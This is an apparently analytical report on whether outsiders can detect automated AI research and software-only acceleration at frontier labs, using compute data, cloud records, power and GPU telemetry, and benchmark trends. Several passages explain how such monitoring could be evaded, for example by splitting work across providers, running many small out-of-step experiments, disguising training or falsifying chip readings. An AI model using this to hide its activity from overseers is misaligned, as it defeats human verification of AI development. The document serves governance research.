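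The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour can replace compute. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but compute becomes a bottleneck if it is below 1. The paper's basic model gives 2.58, well above 1.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As those runs grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

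So the answer depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments, and the data can't settle that. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

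Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is less of a bottleneck than the manufacturing figures imply. Those figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover only the effect of adding workers to a factory, not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

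Forethought's most important argument is that compute matters to researchers only because they need it to run experiments. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only the number of near-frontier experiments matters, and that this number stays the same. Forethought replies that this number has fallen sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

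Steady algorithmic progress may not show that researchers could manage with fewer large experiments, because that progress may itself depend on scaling. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the measured progress came from applying a few methods at ever larger scale. The number of researchers also grew over the same period.

Forethought also finds the limits implied by the manufacturing figures implausibly low. It thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would probably speed up progress at least tenfold, because they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of code. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody can test it yet. Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under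 a year.

But a much smaller acceleration would be enough to mislead outsiders. Even with a limit of six, a company could for a time make several years' worth of software progress in one year on the chips it already had. It would need to buy more chips to speed up at all only if labour and compute were close to perfect complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

### A covert group and a known developer

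A secret group with eight H100s would be very hard to find. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", and his proposed methods for finding covert projects rely heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence work. Such a group could make only limited progress, though. It could reproduce many published methods and invent some of its own, but the 1% validation run described above would take it more than four years. To compete with the leading developers, it would need thousands of chips, and an observer might then find it through satellite images, customs records and power data.

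Finding a known developer's hardware reveals little, because everyone already knows that companies like OpenAI and Google have enormous data centres. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is a million H100-equivalents, 50 times the cluster in the table. A validation run that would expose a secret group could use a small part of such a fleet for a few days, alongside many other jobs, without changing the total that outsiders try to estimate.

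Two of DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, a more compact form of attention and a new mixture-of-experts design, used about 2.75 × 10^23 FLOP of published experiments, or some 8,000 H100-days. The final training run took about 116,000 chip-days on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The experiments therefore used about 7% as much computing power as the final run, though failed attempts would add to that. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the chip-hours, although some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

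Even large clusters can run only so many experiments. If automated researchers produced a hundred ideas a month that each deserved a validation run using 1% of the compute that trained Llama 3.1 405B, testing them all would take as much compute every month as that full training run. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could not keep up, while a million H100s could finish each month's tests in little more than a day. But final training runs keep growing, and a 1% test grows with them. A developer short of compute for experiments can still use inference instead, by having its AI researchers think longer about which ideas to test.

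## Why automated research runs as inference

The third premise is that automated research resembles ordinary inference. This is true of an AI agent's own work, in which the model writes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the result and continues. But the experiments the agent launches can include training.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose an agent has to find a faster way to train a small language model, like the one in the NanoGPT speedrun. One round of its work might go as follows.

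| Step | What runs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the results of earlier experiments | The agent's model processes logs and notes | Inference |
| It proposes a change, such as a new optimiser setting | The agent's model writes text | Inference |
| It edits the training code and fixes errors | The agent's model writes code, and ordinary processors test it | Inference |
| It launches a job | Eight H100s train a new small model for a few minutes | Training |
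| It reads the log | The agent's model processes the new figures | Inference |
| It checks the new small model | The small model predicts text it has not seen | Inference |
| It keeps or drops the change and starts again | The agent's model writes text | Inference |

Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass, which computes how much each parameter contributed to the error. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange their results during training.

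The share of the work that is inference depends on the size of the experiments. A two-minute run on eight H100s costs about 80 cents at $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October 2026, which would pay for 3,000 such runs. But a validation run with 1% of the compute that trained Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $940,000, more than a year of the median researcher's agent use. Automated research therefore looks like inference while the experiments are small, and much less so when the agents test their best ideas at scale.

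Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines research labour and compute in a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If agents do all the labour, labour also uses chips. Suppose the number of research chips is fixed, a share s of them runs agents, and labour grows in proportion to that share. Progress is then proportional to s^0.55 × (1 − s)^0.45, which is highest at s = 0.55, where more than half of the research chips would be running inference. This is a rough guide to where full automation might lead, because the exponents are only one plausible choice and people still do part of the labour.

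So far, more inference has come with more experiments. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although its supply of compute had grown too. In January its agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they also monitored training runs much more, which is one of the tasks they succeed at most often, and gave researchers more technical help. High-level planning still made up very little of their output.

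### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning also relies heavily on inference. The model's attempts at its tasks, which developers call rollouts, are inference. A rollout can be a long session in which the model reads files, runs commands and revises its work, much as a research agent does. If another model grades the attempts, that is inference too. Training adjusts the parameters only afterwards, and the developer then loads the new parameters onto the chips that produce the next attempts.

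The split of chip time between attempts and updates varies. An update takes more arithmetic per token because it includes the backward pass. But a model has to write an attempt one token at a time, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together, which uses the chips more efficiently. Longer attempts therefore tend to shift chip time towards inference, as do attempts that the developer scores and then discards. OpenAI's account of its RL work in the summer of 2026 shows which class of model the chips were used for, but doesn't separate attempts from updates.

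Generating synthetic training data is inference too. A developer might have one model write mathematics problems with solutions and another remove those with wrong solutions. No training takes place until the developer trains a model on the remaining text.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system for reporting how AI companies use their compute. They count RL attempts, evaluations and internal coding agents as internal inference. They also have a category for customer inference that the developer later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it, so that the same computation serves a customer and produces training data. Measuring the chips could not reveal the use in training, because the developer may decide on it only after the computation has finished.

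### How much inference the agents use

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its internal use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all those decisions came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average. The system checks every action before the agent can carry it out, and if the monitor is itself a model, these checks add more inference.

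The table below shows how OpenAI researchers' use of agents grew, valued at list prices. The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, and the September and October figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Agent use per researcher per day, 2026 | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
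| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these prices. The agents' working time grew more slowly than these figures, so part of the increase may have come from researchers moving to more expensive models. In mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October they worked 5.7 such days per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's November report. That is about 46 hours a day, or roughly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

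### What total inference volume would reveal

Outsiders don't know how much inference a developer runs in total, and they would learn little about research even from the exact figure. If 1,000 researchers used agents at OpenAI's October rates, the top 100 would each use at least $23,000 worth of inference a day, and the next 400 at least $2,400 each. Together, these 500 would use at least $3.26 million worth a day. If a billion people use ChatGPT every week, that is about a third of a cent per user per day. Slightly longer answers to customers could raise total inference by the same amount.

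Customer demand also changes fast. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* finds that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. An observer who saw inference grow over those months could have attributed the growth to customer demand.

Revenue doesn't help much in separating customers' inference from researchers'. According to OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, advertising supports free access, while other customers pay by subscription or by usage. Only usage-based payments closely follow the amount of inference. People on individual ChatGPT plans also send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, so inference can grow without new users.

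The total would at least set an upper limit on internal use, and it could become more informative if that use kept growing as fast as it did in the autumn. Use at the 90th percentile roughly doubled between September and October. After five more doublings, the 1,000 researchers in the example would use more than $100 million worth of agents a day. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 at $16.3 billion, or about $45 million a day. Even allowing for the difference between price and cost, internal use on that scale would probably force OpenAI to rent more chips or take some from customers. An outsider would still need an independent estimate of customer demand to tell that internal use was the cause.

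A total can also hide large changes in how a company uses its chips. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so someone who could measure only the total would probably have missed the drop in work on the company's most advanced models.

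### Owned and rented data centres

What outsiders can see depends partly on who owns the machines. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI use their parent companies' chips. Google and Meta also use AI chips for their core businesses, such as recommending advertisements, and only people inside the companies can see which chips do what. Epoch AI, for example, is unsure how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's core business rather than frontier AI.

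The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic can see more. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that besides chip-hours and power draw, providers already record the types of chip a customer uses, how the chips are connected and how much data crosses the network.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use such records to tell training from inference and to measure how much compute each job used. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot verify what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular evaluation. The same limit probably applies to research agents. A provider could tell that a customer was running inference without knowing whether the output went to a paying user or to an agent designing an experiment.

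Billing records may reveal even less than technical records. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long-term contracts. If it pays for reserved capacity, its bill need not change when it moves chips from serving customers to doing research.

Each provider also sees only its own machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several providers. A developer could run its agents at one provider and the agents' training jobs at another. The first would see inference and the second would see small training runs, but neither would have evidence that the agents had launched those runs.

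### Patterns that might give research agents away

Research agents may still use a model differently from most customers. They repeatedly read long files and logs, so their requests have long contexts (all the text a model takes in before it writes its next token). They call tools often, and they can work overnight, when most customers in the same region are asleep.

The developer can see these patterns easily because its own software handles every request. In Dean and Larsen's proposed log, each entry for internal inference records the model, the number of tokens and the API key (a code that identifies the account behind a request). Each entry also links to any research jobs the agent launched. With these records, a company could distinguish its research agents' requests from its customers' and trace an experiment from the idea to the training run.

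A provider that only rents out the machines can see much less. Developers usually process many requests together to use the chips efficiently, and while one agent waits for a tool, the same chips can work on other requests. If research agents and customers share machines, the power and network measurements combine activity from both, so the provider cannot easily pick out one agent's pauses or count its tool calls.

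Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. A company that operates such a service may see more about individual requests than one that only rents out machines. But those requests come from customers, and a developer's research agents don't need to use the service. Epoch AI notes that the developer may not control the chips that run the service, in which case it couldn't reassign them to research.

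Even someone who could see each request might confuse research agents with customers' coding agents. OpenAI's researchers use Codex, a coding agent that the company also sells. Like a research agent, a customer's agent repairing a large program produces long contexts and frequent tool calls, and may run overnight.

The patterns would be more useful if the developer kept its research agents on separate machines. A provider might then notice a steady load at all hours and short training jobs starting nearby. This would be good evidence of automated research, but OpenAI and Anthropic already say publicly that they do it. To judge whether the research was becoming more productive, the provider would need the agents' transcripts or experimental results, which its hardware records do not contain.

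## What power and chip measurements can tell about a workload

A cloud provider or inspector who cannot read an agent's transcripts may still be able to measure how the chips behave. Workload classification uses power, chip or network signals to identify what kind of job a computer is running. Studies from 2026 suggest it can distinguish training from inference quite reliably, at least in tests.

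### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, then runs a backward pass and updates its parameters. Inference doesn't need the backward pass or the update.

On a single chip, the weight update is the clearest sign of training. During the update, the chip probably spends more time moving numbers in and out of memory than calculating, so its power draw briefly dips.

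When thousands of chips train one model together, their combined power draw rises and falls on a much larger scale. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that each chip first works on its own share of the data, and then all the chips stop to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when it stops calculating, and a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that the chips all wait for one another, so their power swings happen together instead of averaging out.

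The cycle usually takes about a second. Computing fills 55% to 80% of it, according to the measurements that *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) draws on.

Inference for many users has no such regular pattern. The server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Reading a new prompt causes a short burst of high power, and these bursts come whenever users send prompts.

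Training also takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). But an observer who doesn't know how much text the chips processed can't use this ratio directly.

To identify training, a classifier has to look at how the signals change over time, because knowing how heavily the chip is being used isn't enough. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them. In 101 of these, the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic was in the same range as for training.

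### Measurements at the chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The probe measured the current about 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

The researchers made 930 recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle.

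Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training or inference. Tested only on models it had not seen before, it classified 97% of recordings correctly. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when the classifier used only one reading in 256, so a simpler probe might be enough.

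In this test, "inference" meant processing a whole text at once, without writing a reply. That made the comparison clean, because each model used the same batch size for inference and most training runs. But the test left out token-by-token writing, which is a large part of what chatbots and research agents do. The workloads also ran in a continuous loop, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. A chip that switches between jobs might be harder to classify.

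In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari needed no probe because they used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second, which does not measurably slow the chip and reveals nothing about the customer's code or data.

The study covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads (one table in the paper lists 16 non-AI workloads). Of the training workloads, 34 were ordinary and 59 were disguised. The 1,404 runs used nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H200.

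The classifier distinguished training from other work in 30-second stretches with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari also left each chip model in turn out of the classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on that model with undisguised work. Accuracy stayed above 99%.

Classifiers trained on data from only one consumer chip were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips, so a provider would want training examples from many kinds of hardware before relying on the results.

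The readings also seem to be accurate. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power readings with those from a plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each one-watt increase in the chip's reading came with an increase of about 0.97 watts at the wall.

### A meter for the whole building

An inspector without access to individual chips may still be able to put a meter on a building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether readings from such a meter could be used to detect a large training run. They simulated a facility because they had no measurements from a real one.

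In the simulation, one main job gets 90% of the peak power available to AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector must classify the main job as training or inference. The small jobs run in both cases, so detecting some training is not enough to classify the main job.

The speed of a real training run changes, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every chip in the job. Searching for a beat at one fixed frequency therefore works poorly, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

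The detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much. The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of pieces and kⱼ is the frequency step that the path occupies in piece j. L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far that frequency stands out from the others in the piece. The second sum counts the steps by which the path moves up or down, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each step. A drifting beat still scores well, because following it costs less than it gains. Random fluctuations also produce a best path, but usually one with a low score.

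The path-following detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs, and all of them when the drift was moderate, with a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of cases without a main training run. A test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady beat, but only 23% at a level of drift where the path-following detector found them all.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity meters used for billing typically record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, so their data would be useless for detection.

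The simulated training is based on published measurements. Its power drops by about 30% during communication, compared with 80% in *EasyRider*. The simulated inference has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues did not check it against recordings of real inference. They based it on how inference software schedules requests and deliberately made it noisy. The 1% false-alarm rate holds only if a real facility behaves like the simulated one.

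Measurements on a single chip can't settle this. On a real A100, an older Nvidia chip, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because a single chip never has to wait for others. The simulated building meter detects training by many chips pausing together, whereas the probe on the H200 detects the parameter update inside one chip.

The building meter is also much less suited to finding the small experiments that make up part of software research. In *EasyRider*'s example, each chip's power swings by 28 megawatts ÷ 50,000, or 560 watts. One training job on 20,000 chips would then swing by 11.2 megawatts. Suppose the same chips instead ran 2,500 unrelated experiments, with eight chips each and the same swing per chip. The experiments would be out of step and would partly cancel out. Independent swings grow roughly with the square root of their number, so the total would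 be about

√2,500 × 8 × 560 watts ≈ 0.22 megawatts

or 2% of the swing from the single job. It would also be spread over many frequencies. The average power draw would be about the same in both cases, so a company could do a great deal of research this way without producing the strong beat that the detector looks for.

All three studies also tested disguised training and found that disguise can lower the detection rate but costs the operator compute.

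### What an alert is worth

In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for power-based detectors. Newer studies make it possible to estimate how many of a detector's alerts would be correct.

Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are training that the customer hasn't declared. A detector with the rates from the building simulation would catch 96% of those 10 and wrongly flag 1% of the other 990. The provider would get about 10 true alerts and 10 false ones, and would have to investigate all 20 to tell them apart.

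In general, if a share p of jobs is undeclared training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The table below applies this to other cases. The rates for chip readings come from Rahman and Tajdari. They are rates for 30-second stretches, but the table applies them as if each job got a single decision.

| Undeclared training jobs per 1,000 | Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
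|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Building meter (96%, 1%) | 9.6 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10 | Chip readings (98.9%, 3.06%) | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 1 | Building meter (96%, 1%) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9% |
| 500 | Building meter (96%, 1%) | 480 | 5 | 99% |

This is why high accuracy in a study can be misleading. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of their classifier's alerts were correct, but more than 60% of their runs were training. If only 1% of jobs were training, three out of four alerts would be false at the same error rates.

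Watching for longer can help. A five-minute check with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that does no large training runs, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results. For each period they calculate

p = (1 + n) / 5,001

where n is the number of 5,000 simulated periods without a main training run that scored at least as high. (This p is a measure of surprise, not the share of jobs in the formula above.) They convert it into e = 1/(2√p), multiply the e values as they come in, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

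A typical period without a main training run has p = 0.5 and e ≈ 0.7, so the product shrinks. A period that barely passes the 1% threshold has e = 5, and five of these in a row trigger an alarm after 25 minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the method raised three false alarms. At that rate, if the provider could watch each of the 990 other jobs in the example for a day, they would cause one or two false alarms instead of ten.

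This improvement depends on false alarms being mostly random, which they may not be. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm. One was a non-AI program that repeated a similar cycle, another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and a third did all the arithmetic of training but discarded the updates. Three classifiers each labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A facility that regularly ran such a load would trigger false alarms day after day, and longer observation would add to the apparent evidence of training.

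Some inference that looks like training could occur in ordinary AI work. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations, in which a model processes a large set of test questions in regular batches. AI companies evaluate their models constantly, so automated research could produce this kind of inference.

### The kind of computation and its purpose

These detectors could help enforce an agreement that bans or limits training, because any large undeclared run would then be a violation. They are less useful for finding software-only acceleration at a company already known to train models. OpenAI, for example, trains models on any normal day, so an alert would give an observer little new information.

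Even a classifier that never made a mistake would give the same answer for jobs with very different purposes.

| Two jobs with different purposes | Correct answer for both |
|---|---|
| A customer's agent repairs a program, or a research agent edits training code | Inference |
| A chatbot answers a user, or a model attempts a task during reinforcement learning | Inference |
| A company fine-tunes a model for a customer, or tests a new optimiser | Training |
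| A final training run uses last year's methods, or methods three times as efficient | Training |

When research agents and customers use the same model, the chips' power draw may contain no information about who receives the output. None of these studies tried to distinguish inference by its purpose.

Tools for monitoring inference are also less developed. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for ways to measure the energy and cost of individual requests or accounts for AI governance, and rated the idea "speculative". It found no vendor that offers per-request energy monitoring. Such monitoring might show that an account used an unusual amount of inference, but someone would still have to find out what the account was for.

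The most interesting question about training is usually whether the company has found a better method. If it uses a more efficient method to train a better model with the same compute, the chips may repeat much the same cycle for as long as before, and a power meter would probably show nothing unusual.

Some new methods could change the signal. The Muon optimiser, for example, adds several matrix multiplications to each update, the part of the cycle that Gargiulo and Kulp found most distinctive, so a sensitive probe could perhaps pick up the difference. But a classifier would probably need labelled recordings of a particular method to recognise it, and nobody outside the company would have those for a secret method. An unfamiliar pattern also wouldn't show that the new method worked better than the old one.

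Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear because it combines them. If a company runs the two on different chips, a classifier could label every chip correctly without revealing that they all belong to the same training run.

### Who could take the measurements

Most outsiders can't take any of these measurements. Satellite images and chip sales data don't show what happens within a second. Using Gargiulo and Kulp's probe requires physical access to the server and probably someone to stay on site. Metering the building requires the owner's permission, and an inspector would have to know what the facility's power draw looks like when no large training runs are under way.

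Cloud providers could collect the chips' own readings from the machines they rent out. A company being monitored could falsify these readings if it owns the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari say an outside regulator would need secure hardware to rule this out.

The providers would still be going well beyond what researchers have tested. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time and did not test inference for many users at once, which is how companies serve their customers. They tested only Nvidia chips, not Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Google DeepMind, one of the largest developers, trains its models on TPUs, so the results may not carry over to it.

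Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that classifying chip activity from measurements like power draw would be difficult if a state was trying to cheat. They thought temporary access to the code could make it feasible, because inspectors could then record measurements from known jobs and use them as labelled examples. But an inspector with that access could learn much more about a company's methods by reading the code than by measuring power.

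A provider could also record how the split between training and inference changes over months. But a growing share of inference, like a growing total, could come from either research agents or customers.

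## Estimating software progress from public models and tests

The models a company releases might show whether its methods are improving, even though measurements inside a data centre cannot. The usual approach is to measure how much more capable a new model is, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and credit the rest to software. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, as the growth left over after they account for extra workers and machines. If the approach worked well for the leading AI models, the fourth premise would be false, because outsiders could tell from published results what caused an improvement.

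### Subtracting what compute explains

Suppose a new model is better than its predecessor by as much as 20 times the training compute would have achieved with the old methods. Effective compute has then risen 20x, and dividing by the growth in physical compute gives the software gain:

software gain = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in physical compute

The software gain is 10x if the developer used twice as much compute as before, but only 2.5x if it used eight times as much. An outsider who knows only that physical compute grew between 2x and 8x can conclude only that software improved between 2.5x and 10x. If the two models came out a year apart, software progress that year could have been either slow or fast.

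The 20x is also an estimate, because benchmarks give percentages and not FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the conversion possible. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

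score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The first GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.)

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

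C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b goes up by Δb, a developer needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among leading models b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6, each year.

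The estimate is very sensitive to k. The three generations gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the last one was so low. A gain of 0.5 on their scale corresponds to 20x effective compute at the average k, 12x at the highest and about 65x at the lowest. With the same 2x to 8x range for physical compute, the software gain in the example could be anywhere from 1.5x to 32x.

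This method also counts any gain that training compute doesn't explain as software progress. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on this scale, which at the average k would normally take 28 times the training compute, yet OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Much of the difference came from reasoning. The formula includes only training compute, so the estimate of software progress includes the effect of extra inference compute as well as any real improvement in method. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for a related reason, since part of the compute behind a distilled model went into training its teacher.

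### Why the yearly estimates differ

Epoch AI's survey of the literature found estimates from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The table below shows the most common ones, along with the survey author's own guess. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The oldest comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

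| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models at each date | about 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Ho and colleagues | The models with the best software at each date | about 9x (3x to 40x) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI | The author's guess for all training, including post-training | about 10x (2x to 50x) |

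Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls after the first model reaches it. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because developers know the goal is achievable, may have read how someone else did it, and can train on the outputs of better models. A developer at the frontier lacks most of these advantages, so a catch-up rate probably overstates how fast its own software improves.

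Catch-up estimates also depend heavily on which models the analyst includes. If the first model to reach some level of capability used far more compute than it needed, the next ones look like a breakthrough. If an efficient closed model got there first but its developer never published the compute, it drops out of the data, and the line through the remaining models becomes steeper. Epoch AI notes that, with only a handful of models at each level, this approach has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000x a year. The 16x and 60x figures come from the same data, but the first is the median across capability levels and the second is a weighted average.

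The 3x estimate stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, where developers have since made some of their largest gains. It also assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the study on compute and research labour discussed earlier, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what the paper reports. Ho, who co-wrote the paper behind the 3x figure, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's survey.

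All these estimates assume that a software gain is the same at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the gain depends on larger clusters. Their reconstruction gives a gain of only 2.23x a year, even at the largest scale they considered.

Better training data also complicates the estimates. It counts as a software gain when it makes a model more capable in general, but developers can also choose data that resembles the benchmarks. Scores then rise faster than usefulness, and the estimate of software progress is too high. Epoch AI thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

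A simpler comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and the scores of other GPT models, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The evidence as a whole supports a several-fold gain each year, but not a more precise estimate.

Estimates of normal software progress are too imprecise for spotting an acceleration. If software normally improves 3x a year and a company doubles its pace, it gets two years' progress in one, or 9x. But 9x is also one of the estimates for an ordinary year. Even an outsider who measured a company's software gain perfectly would still need to know the normal rate.

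### Compute estimates for closed models

Outsiders can't do the division properly for the leading closed models of 2026, because the developers don't publish how much compute they used. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for software progress appeared earlier, has speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP to train, but he based this on Anthropic's total supply of compute, not on evidence about the training run itself.

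If he is right, Mythos used roughly as much training compute as the industry's long-run trend would predict for a leading model in 2026, so an unusually large training run seems less likely to explain its high scores. But the run could still be much larger than the one for Anthropic's previous model. Estimating the software gain requires the ratio of compute between the two models, so an error in either figure directly changes the estimate.

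### Looking for a change in the trend

An outsider can avoid the compute problem by asking only whether capability has started to rise faster. Ho and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. They fitted two straight lines to the leading models' scores and estimated from the data where the first should end and the second begin. With moderate noise, this method detected the change within two to three months.

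The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that only about 23% of alerts were correct, by the formula in the previous section. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

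In the simulations, detection took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated. This matters if one company automates its research before the others, although an outsider could reduce the problem by analysing each company separately.

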